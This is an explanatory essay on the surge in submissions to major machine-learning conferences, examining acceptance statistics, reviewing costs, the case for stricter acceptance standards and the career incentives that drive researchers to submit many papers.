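# Are there too many machine-learning papers, and would stricter acceptance standards help?

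## How machine-learning papers are published, and how many there are

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers publish mainly in three annual conferences rather than journals: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Volunteers review the papers, and each conference accepts roughly a quarter to a third of what it receives. Submissions to all three have multiplied within a decade. Some researchers think that most of these papers add little and that the conferences should accept fewer. Others defend a large open literature, or blame the rewards for publishing and the way the conferences judge papers.

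### From preprint to decision

Machine-learning papers usually become public as preprints, which are versions posted before or without peer review. Researchers post them on arXiv, a free online archive that physicists and mathematicians have used since 1991. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, a study of the archive's monthly counts, Contaldi (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 40,363 papers in September 2026, about half of them labeled computer science.

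Anyone can read a paper once its preprint is posted, so a conference's decision mostly determines whether the paper carries the conference's name. That matters a lot to careers. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) point out in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance as evidence that a paper is good.

Conference review differs from journal review mainly in its timing. As Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rejoinder*, journals take papers all year and often ask for several rounds of revision, while conferences have fixed deadlines, so many papers arrive at once and there is little time to read them. For ICLR 2027, papers were due on 25 September 2026 and reviews were to be released on 5 November, about six weeks later, according to the conference page. The field's journals are small compared with its conferences.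 When NeurIPS (2026) announced a Journal Track, it invited 88 papers from three journals to appear at that year's meeting. Its main track had accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

The organizers first reject papers that break the rules on format or conduct (a desk rejection). About three reviewers then read each remaining paper in full, score it and write comments. Many are reciprocal reviewers, authors with a qualifying publication record who review other submissions in return for submitting their own. The paper's authors answer the reviews, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs all of this and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs do not simply average the scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* describes accepting papers that an area chair argued strongly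 for, against the reviewers, and rejecting highly rated ones after an area chair found a serious flaw.

Authors of a rejected paper can revise it and send it to the next conference, usually only a few months away. This has two consequences for the numbers below. One paper can appear in the totals of several conferences, so submissions overstate the number of distinct papers. And a conference's acceptance rate understates a paper's chance of getting in somewhere. If every attempt had an independent one-in-four chance, three attempts would give 58%. (Real attempts are not independent, since a weak paper tends to stay weak.)

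Reviewers mainly judge a paper's soundness, which is whether its evidence supports its claims, and its significance, which is whether the finding is new and important enough to deserve wide attention. The fields listed in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* show that ICLR's 2026 review form scored soundness and "contribution" separately. In its 2026 guidance, ICML expects area chairs to judge a submission's importance relative to earlier work.

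A "higher bar" for acceptance could mean stricter demands on evidence or stricter demands on importance, and these would keep out different papers. Suppose a team changes one part of a known training method, compares the result fairly with the existing method (the baseline), and runs an ablation, an experiment that removes the new part to see how much it contributed. If the gain is half a percentage point, the paper is sound but incremental, meaning that it makes a small change to known work for a small gain. Another team might report a large gain based on one lucky run, which would be significant if it were true but is poorly supported.

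### Counting the submissions

Organizers publish totals for most years, but the newest and largest numbers are the least certain.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a figure it credits to RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* puts the number at around 40,000. The exact count is probably more reliable.

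The sources for ICML 2026 differ by less. A fact sheet from ICML (2026) lists 24,661 main-track submissions, which is consistent with the "over 24,000" in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Su and colleagues, two of whom helped organize that year's conference, reported 26,600 valid submissions in May. Their count may include papers that later dropped out or papers from other tracks.

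It is unclear how many submissions ICLR 2027 received. The widely repeated figure of 60,000 appears in an October post by the researcher Hiemstra (2026), who attached a screenshot of a claim that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all earlier editions combined. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, citing a report in Nature, wrote that the total looked set to exceed 60,000. Yet by 6 November the public data contained 40,458 papers with ratings, 1,682 desk rejections and 492 withdrawals, or about 42,600 in all, which is about 17,000 fewer than 60,000. ICLR asks authors to register an abstract a week before the paper is due, so the larger number may include abstracts that never became papers, but that is a guess. The 40,458 is the safer figure for measuring growth, because a comparable count exists for earlier years.

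The table's older ICML figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, where participants posted yearly statistics and quoted the organizers' email. The ICLR 2025 row comes from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026), and the ICLR 2026 row from the program chairs' *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*.

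| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Source and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | – | Arbuzov and colleagues, *Change the Funnel* |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | NeurIPS; main track |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | – | Arbuzov and colleagues, *Change the Funnel*, second-hand; about 40,000 in Raffel |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | ICLR fact sheet |
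| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | ICLR program chairs |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | – | Hiemstra; 40,458 with ratings in Arbuzov and colleagues |
| ICML 2021 | 5,513 | 1,184 | *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* |
| ICML 2023 | 6,538 | 1,827 | Same thread |
| ICML 2024 | 9,653 | 2,610 | Paper Copilot for submissions; the thread has 9,473 |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | Same thread; leaves out desk rejections |
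| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | ICML; 26,600 in Su and colleagues |

Acceptances have risen along with submissions. ICML accepted five and a half times as many papers in 2026 as in 2021, and its acceptance rate rose from 21.5% to 26.6%. Venue size did not determine how many papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, as the chairs report that they ended up comfortably below capacity.

### What an acceptance rate is a share of

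The acceptance rate is accepted papers divided by submissions, and it depends heavily on which submissions are counted. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. The organizers desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision, according to the program chairs. (These three figures add up to 59 more than the total, a difference too small to affect the comparison here.) The 5,355 accepted papers are 27.4% of the valid submissions but 39% of the papers that received a decision. The retrospective gives the 27.4% directly after its counts of decisions, so readers could easily mistake it for a share of the papers that received one.

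Withdrawals account for most of the difference, and authors are more likely to withdraw papers that score poorly. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker found that authors at ICLR 2025 withdrew a quarter of all reviewed papers, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of the highest-scoring tenth. Most of these authors probably withdrew because they expected a rejection. Leaving their papers out of the total makes a conference look less selective than it was, so the share of all submissions accepted is the better measure of selectivity. Paper Copilot, a site that tracks these statistics, includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers in the total when it calculates the rates in its *iclr statistics*, but the 26.9% acceptance rate that ICML announced for 2025 leaves out desk rejections. A difference of two or three percentage points between conferences can come entirely from which papers are counted.

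### Growth before and after capable AI writing tools

Machine learning was growing fast long before a language model could draft a paper. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025).

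ICLR offers the cleanest comparison because its deadlines fall on either side of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Reviews for ICLR 2023 came out early that month, so none of its 4,833 reviewed papers were written with ChatGPT's help. ICLR 2017 had received a little under 500 submissions, based on the growth multiple in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026). That is a tenfold rise in six years, or about 47% a year. Between 2023 and 2025, when chatbots were in wide use, the number of reviewed papers grew somewhat faster, by 54% a year.

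The second date is the last quarter of 2025, when several companies released agentic models, which can carry out long tasks, such as running experiments and drafting the write-up, with little supervision. Authors had already submitted to ICLR 2026 by then, and its reviewed papers rose by 65% to 18,791. For ICLR 2027, which came after the releases, the number rose by 115%. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker estimate that the trend of 2023 to 2025 would have produced about 26,400 papers, some 14,000 fewer than the actual number. ICML also doubled between 2025 and 2026, while NeurIPS 2026 grew by 42%.

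The timing suggests that AI agents are a cause, but it is weak evidence by itself, and the arXiv data don't fit that explanation neatly. Contaldi (who had an AI model gather the data, run the analysis and write the first draft) fitted a trend to each subject's monthly submissions and looked for sudden changes in growth. Computer science submissions grew by 24% a year from 2022 to late 2025, compared with 8% for all other subjects, and the acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. A second change, between December 2025 and February 2026, was strong in mathematics, where submissions doubled within a year, but absent from the AI categories. The number of preprints in arXiv's machine-learning category grew by 25% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 20% a year earlier.

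Conference submissions doubled while preprints in the same field continued at roughly their old pace. Perhaps more authors now submit without posting a preprint, or send the same paper to more conferences in turn. Some preprints may also have appeared too late to be counted, because Contaldi's series stops in September 2026 and authors who met ICLR's September 25 deadline may have posted in October. Until someone matches submissions to preprints, the surge in submissions is a poor measure of how much more research the field is producing.

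### More papers, and nearly as many more authors

A growing literature could mean that each researcher writes more or that more people write. Li and colleagues separated the two for the years up to 2025. They split each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four co-authors gets credit for a quarter of a paper. The number of papers *P* in a year then equals the number of authors *A* times the average credit per author *Q*:

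*P* = *A* × *Q*

Between 2017 and 2025, submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold and the number of distinct authors grew 25.0-fold, so submissions per author (*Q*) fell by about 4.5%. The growth in authors accounts for all of the growth in ICLR submissions, and for 98.9% of the growth in computer science submissions to arXiv between 2022 and 2025.

The result holds up when Li and colleagues count only first authors. The growth in authors still explained 91% of the increase from 2022 to 2025, with a modest rise in output per person. Counting only first authors removes the effect of longer author lists, which raise *A* and lower *Q* without any change in the work. The average arXiv computer-science paper had 2.6 authors around 2011 and 4.75 around 2024.

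The steady average does hide a change among established researchers. People who posted computer-science papers on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025 raised their average credit by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. Newcomers to the archive, about two-thirds of the authors in 2025, averaged 0.33 and pulled the overall figure back down. (Many were new only to arXiv: roughly three-quarters of those who arrived between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.)

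The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions, even though more authors should mean more potential reviewers. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68% and its reviewers by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. According to ICLR's submission policies for 2027, about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors, and conferences across the field attribute much of the past year's rise in submissions to papers with no author qualified to review. The organizers expected the share of submissions without a reciprocal reviewer to be much higher for 2027, and they limited how many such papers an author could submit.

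## The case that there are too many papers and the bar should rise

Researchers complained about the number of machine-learning papers long before AI could write them. In 2012 ICML accepted 242 papers, too many to give each one a full talk, and asked its reviewers what to do. ICML (2012) reported that 36% of them supported accepting fewer papers. They could choose several options, and the most popular, at 44%, was a short talk plus a poster. ICML now accepts about 27 times as many papers, and the complaint is no longer mainly about finding time and space for talks.

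Few of the people who want fewer papers set out their whole argument. Put together from several of them, it goes like this:

1. Most accepted papers are incremental.
2. Each one takes up reviewers' time, and then readers' time.
3. As papers multiply, the good ones get harder to find.
4. Acceptance stops telling anyone which papers are worth reading.
5. So fewer and better papers would serve the field more, and conferences should raise the bar.

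### Three claims inside the argument

People who make this argument often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Let *V*(*N*) be how much the field learns from *N* papers, and *c* the time reviewers and readers spend on one more paper.

- The average claim: a typical paper adds little, so *V*(*N*)/*N* is small.
- The marginal claim: the next paper costs more than it adds, so *V*(*N* + 1) − *V*(*N*) < *c*.
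- The total claim: the whole literature teaches less than a smaller one would, so *V*(*N*) < *V*(*M*) for some *M* below *N*.

The average claim can be true of a healthy field. If one paper in a hundred matters and nobody can tell in advance which one, the field has to publish the other ninety-nine to find it. The total claim is much stronger, because it requires the extra papers to do harm. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, 100 of them valuable, and readers find 80 of those. If the field then grows to 10,000 papers, 300 of them valuable, but readers are so swamped that they find only 60, they learn less than before.

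Premise 1 is only the claim about the average. The conclusion requires the claim about the margin or the total, and many complaints go directly from 1 to 5.

### Rushed papers and a "useless signal"

Church (2017) made an early version of the average claim about language processing, complaining in *Emerging trends* that papers reported better and better numbers with less and less insight, and that the literature was turning into a giant leaderboard.

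Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who sat on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board, gave a fuller account three years later in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020). He observed that the overlapping conferences created a deadline roughly every two months. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline, asking for something they could finish in time. He wrote that authors now submitted many papers they would once have held back, and that these might contain errors, lack rigor or "simply be rather incremental". Rejection didn't remove these papers, because authors resubmitted them to the next conference, where new reviewers judged them, until they got in.

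This is the average claim plus part of the marginal one, since every resubmission requires more reviewing. Bengio was drawing on experience, not measurements. He also proposed a milder remedy than a cut in publishing. Authors would first send their work, whenever it was ready, to a journal with fast reviews, and conference committees would then choose what to present from the papers it accepted. This would make the conferences more selective without limiting how many papers the journal publishes.

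Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University went further and proposed that the whole field stop publishing for a year. In comments that the technology site VentureBeat reported in February 2020, Lipton said there was so much noise, even among accepted papers, that having papers had become "a useless signal", which is premise 4. Lipton thought the volume of papers hurt people without high citation counts or good academic positions, presumably because readers who can't rely on acceptance fall back on famous names. So a low bar may hurt newcomers too.

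In *Throwback Thursday*, a post written in 2021 and held back for almost five years, Raffel (2026) similarly wrote that acceptance increasingly meant "this paper is not awful, and the authors got lucky". He wanted hiring and admissions committees to read the work instead of leaning on acceptances, but he did not ask conferences to accept fewer papers. Premise 4 is compatible with either remedy.

The program chairs of ICLR 2027 take the opposite view of what acceptance should do. They describe the most important function of reviewing as helping researchers "separate signal from noise", because nobody can go through all the research alone. The scale supports them. NeurIPS accepted 7,900 papers in 2026, which brings the total for the three main conferences that year to 19,807. At two minutes per abstract, a researcher would need about 660 hours, or more than sixteen working weeks, to skim them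 all. (Nobody has to, of course, since most researchers follow only a few subfields.)

The chairs worry mainly about a shortage of qualified reviewers, so they are making a version of the marginal claim. They also have some evidence that the papers driving the growth are weaker than average. At ICLR 2026, fully reviewed papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted at about half the rate of papers by program committee members, although the chairs add that many papers in the first group were excellent. They responded by limiting submissions and did not announce a higher bar.

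### The reviewing bill for NeurIPS 2026

In *Change the Funnel*, Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the time that reviewers spent on NeurIPS 2026 by multiplying submissions, reviews per submission and hours per review:

30,709 × 3 × 2 = 184,254 hours

That is about 92,000 reviews and 184,000 hours of researchers' time, or 92 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The conference rejected 74.3% of the papers, so about 137,000 of those hours went to reviewing rejected papers.

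Only the number of submissions is a count. The two hours per review is an assumption, and probably a low one. In *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016*, danieltakeshi (2016) reports spending far more than the two hours a faculty member had called a good benchmark. When ISMIR, a music-technology conference, surveyed 46 experienced reviewers, they estimated three hours on average, with answers from 30 minutes to 8 hours. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 88% of reviewers spend over two hours on a journal paper. In *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019) argued for a standard of at least four hours for a complete review. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves assumed three hours in their study of ICLR ratings.

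The assumption of three reviews per paper may also be low. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), ICLR papers received close to four reviews each from 2021 to 2026, though ICLR 2027 papers had only 3.1 by early November. The table shows how the NeurIPS estimate changes with both assumptions.

| Hours per review | Three reviews per paper | Four reviews per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92,000 hours (46 years) | 123,000 hours (61 years) |
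| 2 | 184,000 hours (92 years) | 246,000 hours (123 years) |
| 3 | 276,000 hours (138 years) | 369,000 hours (184 years) |
| 4 | 369,000 hours (184 years) | 491,000 hours (246 years) |

The original estimate is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, and the true figure could easily be 50% higher. The estimate also leaves out the area chairs' time. Sculley and colleagues valued a four-hour review at $1,000. At that rate, the conference's 92,000 reviews were worth about $92 million, or $3,000 per submission.

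The three-quarters figure is the rejection rate, so it doesn't depend on either assumption. It equals the share of reviewing time spent on rejected papers only if reviewers spend as long on a rejected paper as on an accepted one. If a rejected paper took half as long, the share would be 59%.

That share is weaker support for a higher bar than it seems. If NeurIPS accepted only 10% of submissions, 90% of the reviewing time would go to rejected papers, and total reviewing time would stay the same. A higher bar reduces reviewing only if authors respond by submitting fewer papers, which requires them to know where the bar is. Gordon, writing as a second-year graduate student, thought that most people don't know this. Some of the time spent on rejected papers is also useful, since authors can use the comments to improve their work.

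Sculley and colleagues found a clearer case of waste in the worst submissions. At NeurIPS 2018, 1,366 papers had an average score of 4 or below and almost no chance of acceptance, yet they took up more than 4,000 reviews, the full capacity of nearly 700 reviewers. Sculley and colleagues proposed screening out such papers early, which requires no change in the standard for acceptance.

Reviewing is also a small part of the work behind a paper. If one person spent just a month on a paper (about 167 hours), three two-hour reviews would add less than 4%. Reviewing hours matter more than this suggests because few experts can do the work, but the load per person is not clearly too heavy. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites ICLR's own count of 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in 2026, or about four each. It also cautions that such totals don't measure the burden of one more submission,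 which depends on how long reviewers need to understand unfamiliar work and check its claims.

### What the extra papers brought to ICLR

The marginal claim is about additional papers, so an average over all papers can't settle it. ICLR's public ratings allow a rough estimate for 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 11,423, while the share with an average first-round rating of 6 or more (just above the acceptance threshold) fell from 21% to 13%.

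These percentages imply about 1,015 highly rated papers in 2023 and 1,485 in 2025. The conference gained roughly 470 of them from 6,590 additional papers, or about one in fourteen, compared with about one in five in 2023. With four reviews per paper at two hours each, reviewing took about 38 hours for every highly rated paper in 2023 and about 110 hours for each additional one by 2025.

So good papers did take longer to find, as premise 3 predicts, and there were also more of them. Whether 110 hours is too much depends on the value of a highly rated paper, which nobody has convincingly estimated. The comparison also depends on reviewers' standards having stayed the same. Reviewers may have become more reluctant to give high ratings, although Arbuzov and colleagues note that the share of low ratings barely changed, which is slight evidence that reviewers didn't become harsher overall.

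### Would a smaller literature teach more?

The total claim comes mostly from people writing about science as a whole. According to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), Chu and Evans argued in 2021 that a field with too many papers can stagnate because its members struggle to pick out promising new ideas and concentrate on them. The same mechanism is at work in the example above, where readers of a larger literature find fewer of its valuable papers.

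Other authors who seem to make the total claim have evidence only for a weaker one. The physicist Singh (2022), in *Plea to publish less*, cites research showing that the number of papers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while new ideas grew only linearly. If so, the average paper contributes less and less, but the stock of ideas still rises. *The Memory of Science* (2016) warns that the sheer number of papers may keep scientists from exploring distant parts of the literature and so make progress less efficient. Even if each paper then contributes less, more papers could still produce more progress overall.

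There is little direct evidence for machine learning. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* describes output doubling every two to three years while reviewers give each paper less attention. Reviews have become only modestly shorter. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that the average ICLR review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which was still longer than in 2019. But length is a poor measure of attention, particularly now that some reviewers delegate reviewing to an AI system. Machine learning is also a poor example of stagnation, since its systems improved enormously while its literature was growing fastest. They might have improved even faster with fewer papers, but those who think so bear the burden of proof.

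### A fixed bar when papers take less work

The newest argument for a higher bar doesn't depend on the claim that the total number of papers is too high. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about researchers who delegate most of the work to AI agents, points out that the effort of writing a paper used to filter out boring ideas. Few people would spend six months on a boring idea, but they might spend a weekend on it. The likely result is many papers that are technically correct but unexciting, which only a stricter demand for significance would keep out.

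The editors of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) have reached a similar conclusion and are raising their acceptance standard from January 2027. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*, published on December 1, 2026, they write that AI allows much more ambitious work for the same human effort, yet reviewers still judge papers by thresholds similar to those of years ago. Until now, a TMLR paper had to be more interesting than a typical class project, but students can do far more in a class project than they could a year or two ago.

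The editors extend the claim about the average paper: they think a single paper is worth less than it used to be. One could object that a result is no less useful because it was easy to get. An easy experiment that saves other teams from a dead end is still worth reading about. But the editors' example partly answers this. They will treat research that anyone could do with a few generic prompts to an AI agent as a class project, and readers who can produce a result on demand gain little from finding it in a journal. This answer is weaker for work that is easy to repeat but that nobody would have thought to try.

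## Why researchers submit many papers and polish weak ones

Stricter acceptance standards change which papers a conference accepts, but not why people submit them. Some researchers think the rewards for publishing are the real problem and weak papers are mostly a result. Lockwood (2021) writes in *In Defense of the Paper* that "Deans don't read, they only count." On this view, authors could write fewer and better papers, but universities and employers reward them for writing more.

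Economists have long argued that when an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, people put less effort into the rest. Papers are much easier to count than insights, so researchers can end up submitting many papers and polishing weak ones without anyone cheating. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites this economic theory and 2016 work by Smaldino and McElreath, who argued that selecting scientists by their publications can spread weak research practices even if nobody intends it.

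### What an accepted paper is worth

In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?*, a 2026 post about the main language-processing conferences, Reiter writes that many people need a set number of papers at good venues to start or finish a PhD, get a job or win promotion. In software engineering, which also publishes mainly at conferences, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) say in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* that a good academic interview takes ten such papers, and that industrial employers have come to expect the same. Papers can also help with immigration, since applicants for a US green card on grounds of "extraordinary ability" can offer scholarly articles as one of ten kinds of evidence.

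Universities also have reason to count papers, because CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, is based on papers at selected conferences. Peking University's *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (2026) reported 165 papers in machine learning alone and listed staff members with their totals, the highest being 19. High school and college students can also pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course, described by Futurism, in which they are expected to submit work to AI conferences. Its founder claims to have published 113 AI papers in a year, with many of the students as co-authors.

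A simple model shows why such rewards lead people to submit weak papers. Let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *B* the career benefit and *c* the cost of submitting. An author should submit whenever

*p* × *B* > *c*

Once a paper exists, submitting it takes little more than some formatting and perhaps a few reviews in return. If acceptance would bring a job interview, it makes sense to submit with a 25% chance of acceptance, and still with a 10% chance. So a stricter conference could reject more papers without receiving fewer. Zhong (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, likewise blames the volume of submissions on the lack of any immediate downside to submitting unready work or resubmitting rejected papers.

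### Deadlines, thin slices and long author lists

Frequent deadlines discourage researchers from waiting to improve a paper. Lockwood counts about five major conferences a year at which a researcher is supposed to publish. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the current conference model is unsustainable, adds that results go stale quickly. Submission to presentation takes about seven months, and a paper that beat every rival in May may no longer do so at the next deadline. An author who spends an extra six months on better experiments risks losing the claim to novelty. Shaw and colleagues point out that many researchers can get funding to attend a conference only if they present a paper there, which gives them another reason to submit.

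Authors can also split one result into several papers. Lockwood calls the smallest piece of work that can result in a publication the "minimum publishable unit", and argues that any rational author would rather have two thinner papers at two conferences than one better paper at one. Whether that is true depends on each paper's chance of acceptance. For illustration, suppose a full paper has a 50% chance and each half has 30%. Submitting the halves yields 0.6 acceptances on average, compared with 0.5 for the full paper. If a stricter standard cut the chances to 40% and 15%, the halves would yield 0.3 and the full paper 0.4. Stricter standards can therefore discourage splitting, provided that reviewers can tell a thin paper from a full one.

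Co-authorship lets researchers add to their CVs with little extra work, because a paper with five authors usually counts as one paper for each of them. According to figures Zhong took from Paper Copilot, the most prolific first author at ICLR 2025 submitted 7 papers. The most prolific last author, normally the senior member of the team, submitted 34, and one person's name was on 42. It is hard to believe that anyone did much of the work on 42 submissions, although running a large lab explains some of the total and a good supervisor can contribute a lot to many papers.

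The same effect appears across computer science. Li and colleagues found that the average arXiv author appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025, an increase of 53%. The number of authors per paper grew even faster, so output per author fell by 15% when credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors.

### Four ways to make a paper look stronger

Authors who need acceptances will learn what reviewers like. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits in machine-learning papers and suspected that inexperienced and overworked reviewers encouraged these habits.

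One way to polish a paper is to present speculation as explanation. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, made networks much easier to train. Its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, wrote in 2015 that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in these signals as the network learns. They did not say how to measure the drift, yet another paper from 2015 already presented the idea as well known. Later work suggests that the explanation is wrong. A reviewer who sees a large gain and a neat explanation has little reason to question the explanation, since testing it would take experiments and not just another hour of reading.

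Authors also often change several things at once and report the total gain, without the ablations that would show which change produced it. In 2018 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom compared language models after tuning all of them equally well. A design hardly altered since 1997 performed best, and the gains that earlier papers had credited to new designs came from better settings. But reviewers value technical novelty, and a method with three new parts looks more novel than a well-tuned old one.

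The third habit is "mathiness", or mathematics that impresses readers without explaining anything. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, includes a theorem about convex problems, a simpler class that excludes the neural networks people train with Adam. The proof was also wrong. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoc advising him to add equations to a draft because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Checking a proof can easily take longer than the two or three hours a reviewer spends on the whole paper, so a hurried reviewer may give the paper credit for including one.

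Finally, some authors choose loaded or vague words. A 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer", but the classifier had low error only on test images similar to those it had trained on, while dermatologists must diagnose whoever comes in. Such a phrase makes a result sound important. A reviewer without time to examine the comparison may accept it, and journalists and investors then reward it again.

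Lipton and Steinhardt gave examples rather than counts, and acknowledged that they were speculating when they called the habits a growing trend. To avoid embarrassing students, they took their examples mainly from their own work and from established researchers they admired, so the examples are little evidence of whether newcomers or hurried authors write worse papers. The examples show that a paper can have these faults and still be extremely useful, as with batch normalization and Adam, which became standard tools. A stricter demand for significance would not have kept out the papers that introduced them, but a stricter demand for soundness might have improved both.

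Their advice to reviewers follows from the incentives. A reviewer should ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" Suppose one paper reports a gain from a single simple idea and also describes two ideas that failed. Another combines all three ideas, skips the ablations and reports the same gain. The first team did more and told readers more, but the second paper looks more impressive. (AI tools now make the polish almost free.)

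Sculley and three co-authors argued in 2018 that results were improving faster than the rigor behind them, and that this had slowed progress in some areas. Reviewers look for a win over the baseline, so authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. Lockwood describes a common version of this, in which a student changes settings more or less at random until the score rises and then credits a theoretical idea for the improvement. According to *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, reviewers also often fail to see the value of experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, so authors avoid them.

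### Paying reviewers

Researchers get far less credit for reviewing than for publishing. Reiter writes that the shared reviewing system of the language-processing conferences received 17,000 submissions in its current cycle, up from 8,000 a year earlier, and he suspects that much of the increase comes from people who need papers for their careers. He doesn't see why he should volunteer his time to review papers whose main purpose is "to burnish someone else's CV".

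Reiter proposes lowering the bar. He thinks that only a conference meant to certify high-quality science needs intensive reviewing, and that no one can do this well for 17,000 papers in three months. For a conference meant to bring researchers together or give unusual ideas an outlet, he thinks two reviewers and no author response would be enough. The conferences might lose prestige, which Reiter would welcome because people who only want a line on a CV would go elsewhere. That is plausible in the long run, but at first, easier acceptance at a conference that was still prestigious would probably attract more of them.

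Others want to reward reviewers more. In 2025 Kim, Lee and Lee proposed giving reviewers digital badges and having authors rate each review before they see the weaknesses it lists. Zhong objects that reviewers could get good ratings by padding their reviews with praise, and that badges are too weak a reward. In 2026 Francia, Gallinucci and Golfarelli proposed a system, mainly for journals, in which researchers would earn tokens by reviewing and spend them to submit papers.

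Zhong's own plan is a currency called OpenReview Points, after the website that hosts most machine-learning reviews. A standard review might earn 1 point and an emergency review 2, with 3 more for outstanding work. Researchers could spend 5 points to skip a reviewing assignment, 50 to request another expert reviewer for their paper or 100 for free registration. Each submission would also require a deposit of perhaps 10 points, which the authors would lose if the paper was clearly not a fair attempt. Nobody could sell points or give them away.

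Only the deposit would raise *c* in the model above. But the sample point requirements are high. ICLR 2026 reviewers wrote about four reviews each, so at that rate a reviewer would need two and a half conferences to earn 10 points and twenty-five to earn free registration. Zhong stresses that the numbers are placeholders and suggests setting real ones by working backward from the rewards a conference can offer.

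Some conferences already reward reviewers and penalize negligent ones. ICML 2026 gave free registration to its top quarter of reviewers, and NeurIPS 2025 offered it to an estimated 1,900 people. CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because their authors had been grossly negligent as reviewers. Zhong has no data showing that points would work better, and concedes that they would control the number of papers without removing the pressure to produce them.

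### Which of these claims has data behind it

The most quoted and most misleading figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who write that publication rates per author in AI more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year, and project more than six by 2030. But they divide papers by "effective faculty", a count that includes only professors and divides those who work in several areas among those areas. A professor whose group grows from four students to eight can double this figure without anyone writing faster. The increase therefore doesn't conflict with the flat output per author that Li and colleagues found.

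Rising output among established authors is better evidence that pressure makes individuals write more, but Li and colleagues found that the rise was very uneven. They took the top 5% of computer scientists by first-author papers in 2018–2020 and looked at those who published in both 2021 and 2025. The group's average rose by about a third, but its median stayed at two papers a year, which suggests that a minority sped up a lot while the typical productive researcher did not. Rewards could still explain the growth by attracting more people to the field, or they could have lowered the quality of papers without changing the number per person. We can't tell from publication counts whether either happened.

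Some of the better evidence that researchers follow official lists comes from China. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of research evaluation in Hungary, reports that after China introduced its ranking system, Chinese researchers became much more visible at conferences rated A or A* by CORE, an international ranking, but remained rare at those rated B and C. Chinese computer science was also growing and improving, which would explain the increase at the top conferences but would less easily explain their rarity at the lower-rated ones.

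A more recent case is modest evidence against the incentive view. The China Computer Federation, whose list affects promotions at Chinese universities, downgraded IJCAI, a general AI conference, from A to B. According to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report on the 2026 meeting, Chinese authors still submitted over 4,000 papers, more than 60% of the total. Leiphone concludes that people may overestimate the list's influence. But the report gives no Chinese total for 2025 to compare with, and some authors may have started their papers before the downgrade.

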